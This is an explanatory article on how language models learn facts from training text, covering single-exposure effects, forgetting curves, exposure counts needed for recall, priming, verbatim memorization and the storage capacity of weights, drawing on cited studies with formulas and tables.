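# How language models learn facts from repetition and single exposure, and the limits of editing what they know

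## How a language model holds a fact

A large language model is a neural network that continues text by computing how probable each possible next word is. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which developers tune by training the model on very large amounts of text. A user can give the model a fact in the prompt, which is the text the model is to continue, or the model can learn the fact from its training text. If the fact came from training, the model no longer has the sentence that stated it, and only small changes in the weights remain.

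When a sentence in the prompt states a fact, a model can usually use the fact at once and draw conclusions from it. If the same sentence appeared only once in the training text, the model usually cannot produce the fact later. An exposure is one occurrence of a fact in text that training uses to update the weights. Recall means producing the fact from the weights alone, with nothing about it in the prompt.

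Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025), in *New News*, measured the gap with 75 invented news items and 375 questions about their consequences. One item announces that mathematicians have defined the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y, and a question asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. Qwen 2.5 models with 3 billion to 32 billion weights did well when the item stood in the prompt. The same models did badly after further training on the item alone. (The two smallest models, at 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, struggled even with the item in the prompt, so the gap only opens once a model can reason about the news at all.)

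*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash could pick the name that went with a description of a fictional celebrity. The model was given one sentence about each celebrity, with the name first and the description second. It scored almost perfectly when all the sentences were in its prompt, but near zero after being trained on them, because it always preferred names that had come second in some other training sentence.

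### What a training step changes

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the quantity that training tries to raise as

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t} \log P_{\Phi}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

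Here $\Phi$ stands for all the weights, $x$ for any text that comes first, $y_t$ for the next token and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens of $y$ before it. The gradient of this sum gives how much a tiny change in each weight would raise or lower the sum. A gradient step moves all the weights a little in the direction that raises it. The same arithmetic makes "Paris" more probable after "The capital of France is" and a comma more probable after "However", with no separate operation for storing facts.

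A single sentence contributes little to any one training step. When Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) inserted invented passages into the training of an open model for *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, each passage filled part of one sequence in a batch of 2,048, and all of those sequences together determined the step. Much of a passage's effect comes in later steps, because the optimizer, which turns gradients into weight changes, carries 0.9 of its previous direction into each new step. After 50 steps, the passage's contribution has shrunk to about half a percent of its initial size. Meanwhile, every later batch changes the same weights based on its own text, and what the passage added starts to fade.

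Changes this small rarely alter what a model answers, so researchers look at the log-probability of the answer, which is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to each of the answer's tokens. If a step raises the probability of the right answer from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the log-probability rises by about 4.6. That change is large and easy to measure, but the model's reply is still wrong because another word remains far more probable.

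Pretraining is the first and longest run of gradient steps, over a broad corpus. Chang and colleagues began their experiments with versions of OLMo that had already processed between 170 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. Finetuning continues from the pretrained weights with more gradient steps on a smaller, chosen set of text. Full finetuning can change every weight, which requires a lot of computing resources for a large model.

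LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the common cheap alternative. It leaves each original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and trains a small addition to it, so that the model runs with

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. The saving is easy to work out. GPT-3 has a width of 12,288, so a square matrix of that size holds about 151 million numbers. With a rank of 4 (the narrow dimension of $B$ and $A$), the addition has about 98,000. $B$ starts at zero, so the model begins finetuning exactly as it was. Hu and colleagues applied the method only to the attention part of the network and froze the feed-forward part, which is a slightly awkward default for anyone who wants to teach facts, given where the standard account puts them.

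Finetuning a model on a text doesn't guarantee that it will learn what the text says. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to train a model on passages from a reading-comprehension benchmark, then asked it the questions without the passages. It answered 33.5% correctly after training on the passages as written. After a round of reinforcement learning on how to write implications and restatements of a passage, it trained on the ones it generated and answered 47.0% correctly.

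### From subject to answer

Research on recall mostly treats a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Beats Music, is owned by, Apple). Researchers give the model the subject and relation and check whether it produces the object. This definition leaves out much of what people call knowledge, but it makes facts countable.

The networks in question are transformers. Each token has a vector of numbers, its hidden state, and a stack of layers revises these vectors one layer after another. A layer adds two things to each vector. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text. The feed-forward layer (or MLP) works on each position separately, and Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed a way to read it as a store. Leaving out constant terms, its formula is

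$$FF(x) = f(x \cdot K^{\top}) \cdot V$$

Each row of $K$ is a key, a pattern that the incoming vector $x$ matches to some degree. The function $f$ turns the degree of each match into a weight. Each row of $V$ is the value belonging to one key, and the output is the weighted sum of the values. In the 16-layer model studied, one key responded to text that breaks off inside a time range, such as "between 3 pm and 7". Graduate students looked at 160 sampled keys and found a recognisable pattern for every one. However, the output blends many values. A typical input activated hundreds of the 4,096 key-value pairs in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual pair.

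*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traces how a stored fact reaches the answer in two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, using prompts like "Beats Music is owned by". First, the early feed-forward layers add information associated with the subject to the vector at its last token ("Music"). Next, the relation ("is owned by") reaches the final position, where the model predicts the answer. Attention at that position then extracts the attribute that fits the relation from the subject's vector. The evidence comes from switching off parts of the models. Cancelling the early feed-forward layers in GPT-2 cut the share of subject-related words in the subject's vector by about 88%, while cancelling attention cut it by less than 30%. Blocking the final position from attending to the subject lowered the probability of the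 answer by up to 60%.

This is the standard picture, and it is a simplification. Even in that study, some attention components held subject–attribute pairs in their own weights, so the feed-forward layers were not the only store. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found the expected pattern in GPT and LLaMA models, but in Qwen-based models the earliest attention layers mattered more than the feed-forward ones. (Their tests disagreed at first: severing those attention layers changed little, and only a blunter method that blocked their output altogether confirmed the result.)

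Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, call the view that facts sit in specific feed-forward layers "simplistic and misleading". They searched for the smallest set of layers that must process the subject before LLaMA 3.1 8B or Qwen3 8B can give the right answer. The sets averaged about six and eight layers respectively, often with gaps between them, and for roughly 80% of facts a second, deeper set also worked. They leave open whether a model ever uses the second set in normal operation. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that each fact is stored in one place. The key-value picture is best treated as a rough approximation, useful mainly because the methods for editing single facts started from it.

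### Three tests of one fact

Whether a model has learned a fact depends heavily on how you ask. Chang and colleagues separate three levels of learning, and most of the later evidence depends on the differences between them. An invented fact from *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) can illustrate the levels: Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. Suppose the training text contains the sentence "A cure for Blue Striped Axzazari is Hoibalbali", and another document mentions that Hoibalbali comes from yew bark.

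The easiest test of a learned fact is to have the model complete the sentence it was trained on. Given "A cure for Blue Striped Axzazari is", it has to supply the last word. A harder test paraphrases the sentence as a question, such as "Which medicine do doctors give for Blue Striped Axzazari?" The hardest is composition, where the model has to combine the fact with other facts to answer a question that none of them answers alone, such as "The cure for Blue Striped Axzazari comes from the bark of which tree?"

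A model can pass the first and fail the third because training raised the probability of "Hoibalbali" after one particular run of words, and the question about the tree contains neither those words nor the name. The model has to retrieve the name as an intermediate step, where training never required it, and then use it to retrieve the answer. Putting both sentences in the prompt mostly solves the problem, since attention can connect them. Writing out intermediate steps also helps, but only if the first retrieval succeeds.

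A model can learn a fact in one wording and completely fail to produce it in another. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained a small model on invented capitals, always in the form "The capital of X is Y". The model completed that sentence correctly for 99.5% of the countries tested. When prompted with the list entry "- Capital of X:", it scored 0%, and it still scored 0% after four times as much training. An otherwise identical model was first trained on examples about other countries in five forms, including questions and dialogue but not the list entry. After the same training on the new capitals, it completed the list entry correctly for 97.7% of them.

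Jang and colleagues tested whether the first model had learned the capitals only weakly. They took the hidden state just before the answer from the trained wording and put it into the failing list prompt. Accuracy rose from 0% to 96.3% with the weights unchanged, so the capitals were in the weights, but the list prompt did not bring them out. The experiment shows that a wrong answer is poor evidence that a fact is missing, although these models had at most 1.5 billion weights, and larger models have had far more training on varied requests.

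Tests can also overstate what a model knows. Many studies count a fact as known when the model fills in one blank correctly, but Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defining Knowledge* that a model may complete one sentence about Germany's capital with Berlin and a reworded one with Hamburg. Davidson and colleagues found that models learned to confirm a new fact, when asked whether it was true, before they could state it. Even a model that completes both versions of a sentence correctly and confirms the fact may not believe it, because belief depends on what else the model accepts.

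### Why the facts have to be invented

Measuring how many exposures a model needs to learn a fact requires counting them, which nobody can do for a real fact such as Abraham Lincoln's birthplace. The training corpora of many models are secret, and Davidson and colleagues note that the public ones are so large that it is nearly impossible to estimate how often a given fact occurs. Searching for the sentence doesn't solve the problem. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) observe in *Physics of Language Models* that a filter that removed a test question from the data would still miss versions of it in French or in broken English. A correct answer might then come from a biography of Lincoln or from a quiz page with the same question on it. Experimenters can count exposures to an invented fact because it is absent from the data until they add it, and they control every addition.

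Researchers have built two main kinds of test material on this basis. In the first, they inject invented facts into real pretraining. Chang and colleagues had GPT-4 write passages about fictional but realistic things, among them a "Zorgon-Calidus government" of Mars. They then resumed the pretraining of OLMo, a model whose data and intermediate versions are public, and replaced small parts of the ordinary text with the passages. They inserted some passages once and repeated others ten times, 100 steps apart, either word for word or reworded. As ordinary training continued, they tracked the log-probability of the answers to 1,800 test items, divided equally among the three levels.

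The second kind is a synthetic population. Allen-Zhu and Li generated 100,000 people and drew each one's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random. A program turned the attributes into six-sentence biographies, with sentences such as "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996", choosing a template for each sentence from about 50. They pretrained small models from scratch on only these biographies, finetuned them on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. Because the attributes are random, a model has little chance of guessing them. There are 67,200 possible birth dates, for example. The exception is the city where a person works, which is determined by the employer. Many of the companies are in New York, so a model that always answers "New York" does rather well on that question.

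Injection preserves the competition from ordinary text, which causes much of the forgetting, but it is practical only for models with public checkpoints and data. The biographies allow complete control over what a model has been trained on, but the models are small and the biographies vary very little.

Both also rely on invented facts that have few related facts, which limits how well their numbers apply to real ones. Lampinen and colleagues built a larger set of facts in nonsense words, with 110 categories arranged in a hierarchy copied from real animals and objects. Plain finetuning on this set did produce some correct reversals, probably because other sentences in it supported the same conclusion. News of an actual election comes with many sentences that imply the result without stating it, so counts from isolated invented facts probably overstate how many direct statements a real fact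 like this needs.

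## What a single exposure does to a model

Chang and colleagues' experiment with OLMo is still one of the most detailed studies of what an exposure does, because they measured the model after every gradient step. Of their 120 passages, they showed the model 40 once, 40 ten times word for word, and 40 ten times with rewording. They ran this on models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, each at three points in pretraining (after roughly 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens). After the 1,000 steps with insertions, they trained for another 1,500 steps on ordinary text alone to see how quickly the gains would fade.

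### A jump and a slow fade

Each time a passage appeared, the log-probability of the answers rose sharply within a few steps and then began to fall. The rise was largest when the test repeated a sentence from the passage, smaller when it reworded the sentence, and smallest when it required composition. Passages repeated word for word produced larger rises than reworded ones, but more of the rise faded afterwards, so by step 2,000 the net gains were about equal.

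Chang and colleagues describe this pattern with two measures. Let $\ell(q;\theta_t)$ be the log-probability of the answer to test item $q$ just before step $t$. The $i$-th exposure comes at step $t_i$, and $m_i$ is the step within the next 50 at which the log-probability peaks. Effectivity is the size of the jump:

$$\mathcal{E}(q,i) = \ell(q;\theta_{m_i}) - \ell(q;\theta_{t_i})$$

Retainability is the share of the total gain that is left $t$ steps after the peak of the last exposure, number $N$:

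$$\mathcal{R}(q,t) = \frac{\ell(q;\theta_{m_N+t}) - \ell(q;\theta_{t_1})}{\ell(q;\theta_{m_N}) - \ell(q;\theta_{t_1})}$$

The ratio equals 1 at the last peak and 0 when the log-probability has returned to its value before the first exposure. If the exposures barely raised a passage's log-probability, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio can take extreme values, so Chang and colleagues removed outliers before averaging.

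Average retainability fell in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of the number of steps:

$$\Delta\mathcal{R} \approx -a \log\frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

The decay constant $a$ measures how fast the model forgets. A model loses as much of its gain between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. The line fits well for original and reworded sentences ($R^2$ above 0.80) and less well for composition (above 0.65). Chang and colleagues call this a power law, which is accurate for the probability itself, because the probability falls as a power of $t$ when the log-probability falls in proportion to $\log t$.

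The paper doesn't give the base of the logarithm, but its estimates suggest base 10. For word-for-word repetition in the 7-billion-weight model at 500 billion tokens, it estimates that the gain on original sentences reaches zero at log(tokens) = 11.02. With natural logarithms, that would be about 61,000 tokens, less than 2% of a single batch of 4.19 million. With base 10, it is 105 billion tokens, or about 25,000 steps. The decay constant also suggests base 10. A base-10 line with a slope of 0.25 that reaches zero at 25,000 steps has a value of 1.10 at step 1, close to the 1 that the definition requires at the peak, whereas natural logarithms would give 2.5.

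The table gives the decay constants for this checkpoint, with the estimated points of complete loss converted to steps.

| Test | Repeated word for word: decay constant | Steps to zero | Repeated in new wordings: decay constant | Steps to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | 0.25 | 25,000 | 0.21 | 56,000 |
| Reworded sentence | 0.25 | 23,000 | 0.23 | 21,000 |
| Composition | 0.20 | 50,000 | 0.15 | 181,000 |

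Each exposure improves composition the least, but that improvement lasts longest. New wordings slow the forgetting at this checkpoint, but at 1.5 trillion tokens the improvement in composition faded faster with new wordings (a decay constant of 0.19) than without them (0.16).

### How long a trace lasts

Suppose that one exposure raises the log-probability of an answer by 0.5, which makes the answer about 1.65 times as probable. (The 0.5 is only for illustration.) With the line for original sentences repeated word for word,

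$$\mathcal{R}(t) \approx 1.10 - 0.25\,\log_{10} t$$

The model keeps 60% of the gain from the first exposure after 100 steps, 35% after 1,000 and 10% after 10,000. A second exposure therefore takes it from 0.30 to 0.80 after 100 steps, and from about 0.18 to 0.68 after 1,000. After 25,000 steps none of the gain is left, so the second exposure reaches 0.50, as the first did.

Ten exposures, 100 steps apart, would bring the gain to between 1.2 and 2.5. The lower figure assumes that the whole gain starts fading afresh after each exposure, and the higher one assumes that older gains keep fading at the slow pace they have already reached. Even a gain of 2.5 would only raise an answer's probability from one in a million to about one in 80,000, so the model would still produce a different answer.

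This arithmetic goes slightly beyond the data. Chang and colleagues fitted the line to the total gain after ten exposures, and they report no decay constant for passages that appeared once. But they found that the jump was somewhat larger at the first exposure and stayed about the same size from the second to the tenth, so adding up equal gains is reasonable.

The point where the line reaches zero gives the learnability threshold, the longest gap between exposures at which learning still accumulates. If a fact comes up less often than that, each exposure starts from scratch, and the model will not learn the fact however long training continues. Chang and colleagues propose this as a reason models do badly on the long tail, the many facts that appear only rarely in training data. But a gap below the threshold does not guarantee learning. In the example, a second exposure after 10,000 steps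 brings the gain to only 0.55.

The threshold of 25,000 steps is an extrapolation and is best read as an order of magnitude. Chang and colleagues observed only 1,500 steps of forgetting, at which point the fitted line is still at about 0.31. The line reaches zero nearly 17 times further out, and because the scale is logarithmic, a small change in slope moves that point a long way. Their estimates for the 7-billion-weight model range from 72 billion tokens to more than a trillion, depending on the checkpoint, the test and the kind of repetition. They also expect the true threshold to differ between facts, for example because related facts support some of them or because the data contain conflicting versions.

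Other experiments support the finding that the effect of a single exposure fades. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, trained an OLMo model from scratch on 210 billion tokens and tracked individual batches. The probability of a batch's text rose sharply immediately after the model trained on it, then lost much of that gain. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, inserted the same texts into training corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. A password that appeared once left a stronger trace when the corpus was smaller. They also inserted texts at different phases of training and found that a model can forget a text it saw early if it doesn't see it again.

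### Why batch size matters

Chang and colleagues repeated the experiment with batches of 128 sequences instead of 2,048. Each passage then made up a much larger share of its training step, and the jumps were generally bigger. But the gains also disappeared after far less text. For original sentences repeated word for word, the estimated time until the gain vanished completely fell from 105 billion tokens to 2.8 billion.

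Most of that drop follows arithmetically from the smaller batch. A batch one-sixteenth the size uses one-sixteenth of the tokens per step, so the same amount of text brings sixteen times as many updates, and each update can undo some of the gain. Counted in steps, the point of complete loss only moved from 25,000 to about 10,800, a factor of 2.3. This remaining difference is hard to interpret because Chang and colleagues tried only two batch sizes and restarted the optimizer from scratch for the smaller one. It is clearer that with small batches, a fact has to come up more often per billion tokens to leave anything lasting. Composition had the largest drop, 71-fold in tokens, and lost the longer retention it had with large batches.

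### No faster with practice

By Chang and colleagues' measure, a model doesn't learn more from each new exposure as it processes more text. Average effectivity, the measure they used, was about the same at 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. Developers lower the learning rate (the size of the training steps) as pretraining goes on, which could have hidden an improvement, but the result held when all three checkpoints used the same constant rate. The 7-billion-weight model did gain more per exposure than the smaller one. Chang and colleagues suggest that more training data helps mainly because more facts then come up often enough to accumulate.

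This seems to conflict with Cao, Tang and colleagues (2023), who found in *Retentive or Forgetful?* that longer pretraining improves a model's memory. They taught two older models, BERT and GPT-2, 10,000 facts about each of 23 relations, such as birthplace, one relation at a time in repeated cycles. Models without pretraining forgot each relation almost as soon as the next one began, however many cycles they went through. Pretrained models gradually came to retain all 23, and those with more pretraining learned them faster and better. However, Cao and colleagues measured accuracy over many exposures, and their comparison included models with no pretraining. The earliest checkpoint of the 1-billion-weight model in the OLMo experiment also learned erratically. A model may need some pretraining before it can retain facts, but benefit little from more after that.

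*LMEnt* (2025), which follows facts about real entities through pretraining, found that models acquired the most facts in the last stretch, when the learning rate was lowest. This count is weak evidence of how much models learned from each exposure. It may also be higher because the facts seen last had the least time to fade.

What a model already knows about the subject also seems to matter. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) further pretrained models on documents with updated facts. The models improved briefly on entities that were common in their original data, and hardly at all on rare ones. Chang and colleagues used only passages about things new to the model, so their result can't show such a difference.

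Children get faster at learning words as they grow older. Frank (2026) analysed parents' reports of which words 1,841 children could say in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*. The children were between 8 and 36 months old and were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. Frank's model treats each time a child hears a word as a drop falling into that word's bucket, and the child learns the word when the bucket is full. In this model, the odds that a child says a given word grow with age $t$ as $t^{\kappa}$. If every drop is the same size, $\kappa$ is 1, and doubling a child's age doubles the odds.

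The estimates of $\kappa$ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. At 10.6, doubling a child's age multiplies the odds by about 1,500, so children need far fewer exposures to a word as they develop. In Frank's example, a toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" a day after hearing it a few times at the zoo.

For comparison, Frank trained GPT-2 models on 24 million words of speech to children, roughly what a child has heard by age three, and estimated this exponent for each word. The values clustered around 1, which indicates no acceleration. Frank also found no acceleration across separate models trained on increasing amounts of the data, from half a million words to all 24 million.

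Frank's models learned ordinary words from a small corpus, and the OLMo models learned invented facts in the middle of an enormous one, yet neither learned more from each exposure as training went on. The comparison with children is looser because it rests on a statistical fit to parents' reports, and because children's memory and processing speed also mature over these years, which could account for some of the acceleration. Children also use the language they already know to work out what new words mean. A language model can do something like that with a new word in its prompt, but nothing in these results suggests that ordinary pretraining makes weight updates more efficient.

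### When very few exposures matter

Surprising text can change a model's answers to unrelated questions after only a few exposures. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained models on 1,320 short texts, one text per experiment, in *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It*. Each text contained one of twelve keywords, such as "vermilion". One text included the odd claim that people associate joy with the colour vermilion. A model trained on it also described sand, polluted water and human skin as vermilion.

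Sun and colleagues call this priming and measure it as the average factor by which the keyword becomes more probable after prompts on the same theme $X_T$, such as "The color of polluted water is":

$$S_{\text{prime}} = \mathbb{E}_{X_T}\left[\frac{P_{\text{after}}(x_{\text{key}} \mid X_T)}{P_{\text{before}}(x_{\text{key}} \mid X_T)}\right]$$

The best predictor of priming was how probable the keyword was in its own text before training. Training on the text caused priming when this probability was below about one in a thousand, and very little when it was higher. The pattern held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. The link between low probability and priming was much weaker when the text was in the prompt instead of the training data.

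The experiments don't show that one exposure is enough. In most of them, the text appeared in 20 to 40 consecutive batches. When Sun and colleagues spaced the exposures 20 steps apart, the relationship between surprise and priming was clear after three. Each batch also held only eight examples, so the text had far more influence on each training step than a document has in pretraining.

The reason surprising words spread like this is unclear. One possibility is that a surprising word needs a larger change in the weights, which then spills over. Priming rose with memorization of the text in PaLM 2, as this would predict, but not in Llama or Gemma. When Sun and colleagues discarded the largest 8% of the weight updates, priming in PaLM 2 fell by a median of 96%, while the model still memorized the text almost as well. Rewriting a text so that it led up to the surprising word in smaller steps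 lowered priming by a median of 75%. Both results suggest that a model doesn't need the spillover to learn the text.

Models can also reproduce some passages word for word after a single pass. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, finetuned models on a million 128-token sequences, showing them each sequence once. They then gave the model the first 50 tokens of a sequence and checked whether it produced the next 50 exactly, leaving out sequences it could already complete before finetuning. A Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights reproduced 0.015% of sequences from general web text and 4.6% of those from a collection of company emails. Among Qwen models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion weights, each doubling in size raised the rate by roughly 30% to 80%, depending on the data.

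Even in a single pass over the data, a model can see parts of a sequence many times, because the same fragments recur in other sequences. Borkar and colleagues counted how often each sequence's eight-token fragments appeared elsewhere in the finetuning data, and compared memorized sequences with others that were equally easy for the model to learn. In mathematical web text, memorized sequences that the model learned quickly had a median of about 4,700 occurrences, against 35 for similar sequences that it did not memorize. Much of what looks like memory of a text seen once is probably memory of repeated boilerplate.

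A model is also more likely to memorize a sequence that it learns easily. Borkar and colleagues took one gradient step on each sequence separately, always starting from the original model, and measured how much the model's prediction error on that sequence fell. In four of the six datasets, between 39% and 78% of the memorized sequences were in the quarter whose error fell most, compared with sequences that had a similar starting error. A model needs only a small update to learn a passage that is close to text it already predicts well.

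Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, looked at why some rare passages survive the rest of pretraining. They studied sequences that Pythia models can complete word for word although the training data contain them five times or fewer. The change in a model's error on a sequence $x$ from one part $u$ of a weight update is

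$$-\,\lVert \Phi(x) \rVert \, \lVert u \rVert \, \cos(\Phi(x), u)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the gradient of the error on $x$, averaged over the step. The cosine measures how far the update points in the direction that would lower the error. If it is negative, the update makes the model worse at that sequence, and if it is zero, the update leaves the sequence alone.

For the rare memorized sequences, the cosine with updates from other training data stayed around zero, so later training mostly passed them by. For memorized sequences that appear more often in the data, it was negative for most of training. Other text kept overwriting them, and they needed repeated exposures to survive. But rare sequences that the model did not memorize also had a cosine near zero, so escaping interference isn't enough. What set the memorized ones apart was how well they aligned with updates from their own exposures,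 at about 0.25 compared with 0.18. (These figures come from simulated exposures at saved checkpoints and only 32 sequences per group.)

Such cases are compatible with the fading that Chang and colleagues measured, because they measured an average and such cases are rare. They also depend on how developers train the model. *Apertus* (2025) reports no word-for-word memorization in two open models, even of passages that appeared 128 times in training. Their training used the Goldfish loss, which leaves selected tokens out of the loss calculation so that the models never learn a passage as one unbroken string.

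### What the trace lets a model do

Chang and colleagues measured only probabilities, not whether the gains changed a model's answers. Bordt and Pawelczyk used the same kind of invented passages but also asked the model questions about them. Every 1,000 steps, they measured the probability the model assigned to the facts and adjusted the number of insertions to keep it on a planned path. By the end of training, that probability had reached 0.05, and the model answered only 25% of those questions correctly.

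Training on a text once leaves something specific to that exposure in the model's weights, but finding it takes a purpose-built test. The standard test compares how well the model predicts texts from its training data with how well it predicts other texts. Bordt and Pawelczyk found that this test gave no signal for ordinary text the model had seen once. They could detect single exposures when they had marked the text in advance, either with a very rare token or, more reliably, with a particular pattern of noise added to the model's input.

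A faint trace affects the model's behaviour mainly by helping it learn more from the next exposure, provided that exposure comes soon enough. The few passages that a model can recite after one pass are less of an exception than they seem, because Borkar and colleagues' test gives the model 50 tokens of the original text to continue from, while a question about the same passage gives it none.

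## How many exposures a fact needs

If exposures come close enough together, their effects add up until the model gives the right answer. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) measured how many exposures that takes. They invented 2,048 facts, such as "Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks", and had a language model write 200 to 300 short documents about each, from blog posts to advertisements. They mixed these documents at various rates into the pretraining data of models with 360 million weights, then tested each fact with five multiple-choice questions with four options each.

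Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures. It climbed fastest up to about 300 exposures and levelled off near 1,000. In English, accuracy rose from 34% for facts the model had never seen to 96%. A logarithmic curve between those end points would rise about 21 percentage points for every tenfold increase in exposures, so the first ten exposures would help about as much as the last 900.

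The numbers depend on the material. When Gaber and colleagues used invented people with common names, accuracy started at 60% and levelled off around 87%, possibly because some of the answers were true of real people with those names. The experiment's design also partly explains why accuracy levels off near 1,000 exposures. At 96% there is little left to gain, and with at most 300 documents per fact, most exposures beyond that point repeat a document the model has already trained on.

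Choosing among four answers is easier than recall, so these counts are probably too low for a model that has to produce the answer itself. The exposures were also close together. The run took 4,600 steps, so even a fact with 20 exposures came up about every 230 steps, which left little time for forgetting. Exposures in a language other than that of the test added almost nothing.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested smaller counts in *Octen-WebGR*. They trained models to name the web page that a search query leads to, a kind of factual recall with a very large number of facts. In one experiment, a model with 0.6 billion weights learned 32 million pages from two queries each. After two exposures per query, the right page was about 4.5 times as probable as before; after four, 10 times; after eight, 38 times; and after 16, about 220 times. Each doubling of the exposures increased the gain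 in log-probability by about half.

After 16 exposures, the model ranked the right page first for 67% of the queries it had trained on. A model with 14 billion weights reached 64% after two exposures. Larger models learn more from each exposure, but repetition can make up for a large difference in size, at least on the queries used in training.

### How much fits in the weights

In a later part of their work on synthetic biographies, Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much a model can store if every fact gets plenty of exposures. They pretrained models with between 1 million and 500 million weights on biographies of up to 20 million people, and counted the stored knowledge in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The capacity ratio is the number of bits stored per parameter (another word for a weight):

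$$R = \frac{N\left(\log_2 N_0 - \ell_{\text{name}}\right) + N\left(\log_2 S_0 - \ell_{\text{value}}\right)}{P}$$

Here $N$ is the number of people, $P$ the number of parameters, $N_0$ the number of possible names and $S_0$ the number of possible combinations of attributes. The two $\ell$ terms are the model's average remaining uncertainty, in bits, about a name and about the attributes that go with that name. A model that has learned nothing about the attributes scores zero on that part, and one that predicts them perfectly scores the full $\log_2 S_0$ bits per person.

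With 1,000 exposures per fact, the best models stored slightly more than 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. With 100 exposures, the best stored slightly more than 1 bit per parameter. Reducing exposures tenfold therefore roughly halved storage, which is consistent with the flattening curve that Gaber and colleagues found.

To turn these ratios into people, start with the bits in one biography. There are 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 majors, 263 employers and two pronouns, so the attributes hold

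$$\log_2(67{,}200 \times 200 \times 300 \times 100 \times 263 \times 2) \approx 47.6 \text{ bits}$$

The birth date accounts for 16 of these bits, and the work city for none, because it follows from the employer. The model also has to learn which of the $N_0$ = 160 million possible names occur, which takes about $\log_2(N_0/N)$ bits per person for $N$ people. For a million people, that adds 7.3 bits each, bringing the total to about 55 bits per biography. Dividing a model's capacity by the bits per person gives the following totals.

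| Model size | People stored after 1,000 exposures (2 bits per parameter) | People stored after 100 exposures (1 bit per parameter) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million weights | 350,000 | 170,000 |
| 100 million weights | 3.8 million | 1.9 million |
| 500 million weights | 20 million | 9.7 million |

These are upper limits in one respect, because the ratio counts partial knowledge and a model at its peak can still answer unreliably about many people. Allen-Zhu and Li got near-perfect answers as long as the data needed no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, which would be about 3.4 million people for the model with 100 million parameters.

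These results add to the evidence that feed-forward layers are not the only place a model stores facts. After 1,000 exposures, models without feed-forward layers stored about as much per parameter as ordinary models. After 100 exposures, removing the feed-forward layers reduced the amount stored per parameter by a factor of more than 1.5. Feed-forward layers therefore seem to help a model learn from fewer exposures.

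Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured the maximum amount of information a model can store. They trained small GPT-style models on random strings of 64 tokens, with each token drawn from 2,048 possibilities. Each token carries 11 bits, so each string contains 704. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so a model can only memorize them. As the researchers added strings, the total amount memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training with 32 bits per weight instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8, so most of the added precision was not used for memorization.

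Reaching that ceiling also takes many exposures. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps, using 2,048 strings per step. In a set of 8 million strings, each string came up about 256 times, and a model with roughly 8 million weights memorized little more than half as much as it could from smaller sets. They expected the amount memorized to keep rising with more training.

The figures of 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter measure different things. The lower one counts only names and attributes, although the model also has to use some of its weights for the sentences around them. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats the two figures as a rough range for factual capacity, but the true range may be wider. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed Morris and colleagues' procedure with random labels and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. All three experiments found that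 capacity grows roughly in proportion to model size, which makes that finding much more reliable than any particular constant.

It is even less clear what this means for real knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion weights could store 14 billion bits, more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. By contrast, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* reports an estimate by Lu and colleagues (2024) that a model would need about a trillion weights to memorize every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, even with 100 passes over the data.

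Lack of space probably doesn't prevent a model from recalling facts it has seen only a few times. Xu and colleagues estimate that their main model, which has 4 billion parameters, stores only 0.66 bits per parameter. They also compared training on 8 million and 32 million pages, using queries that were followed by similar amounts of further training. For these queries, the larger set didn't reduce recall of the first half of the page's identifier, which is equally hard to predict in both sets. How much recall a query lost depended on the training that came after it. These results don't rule out a capacity limit at higher exposure counts, since the experiments never reached one.

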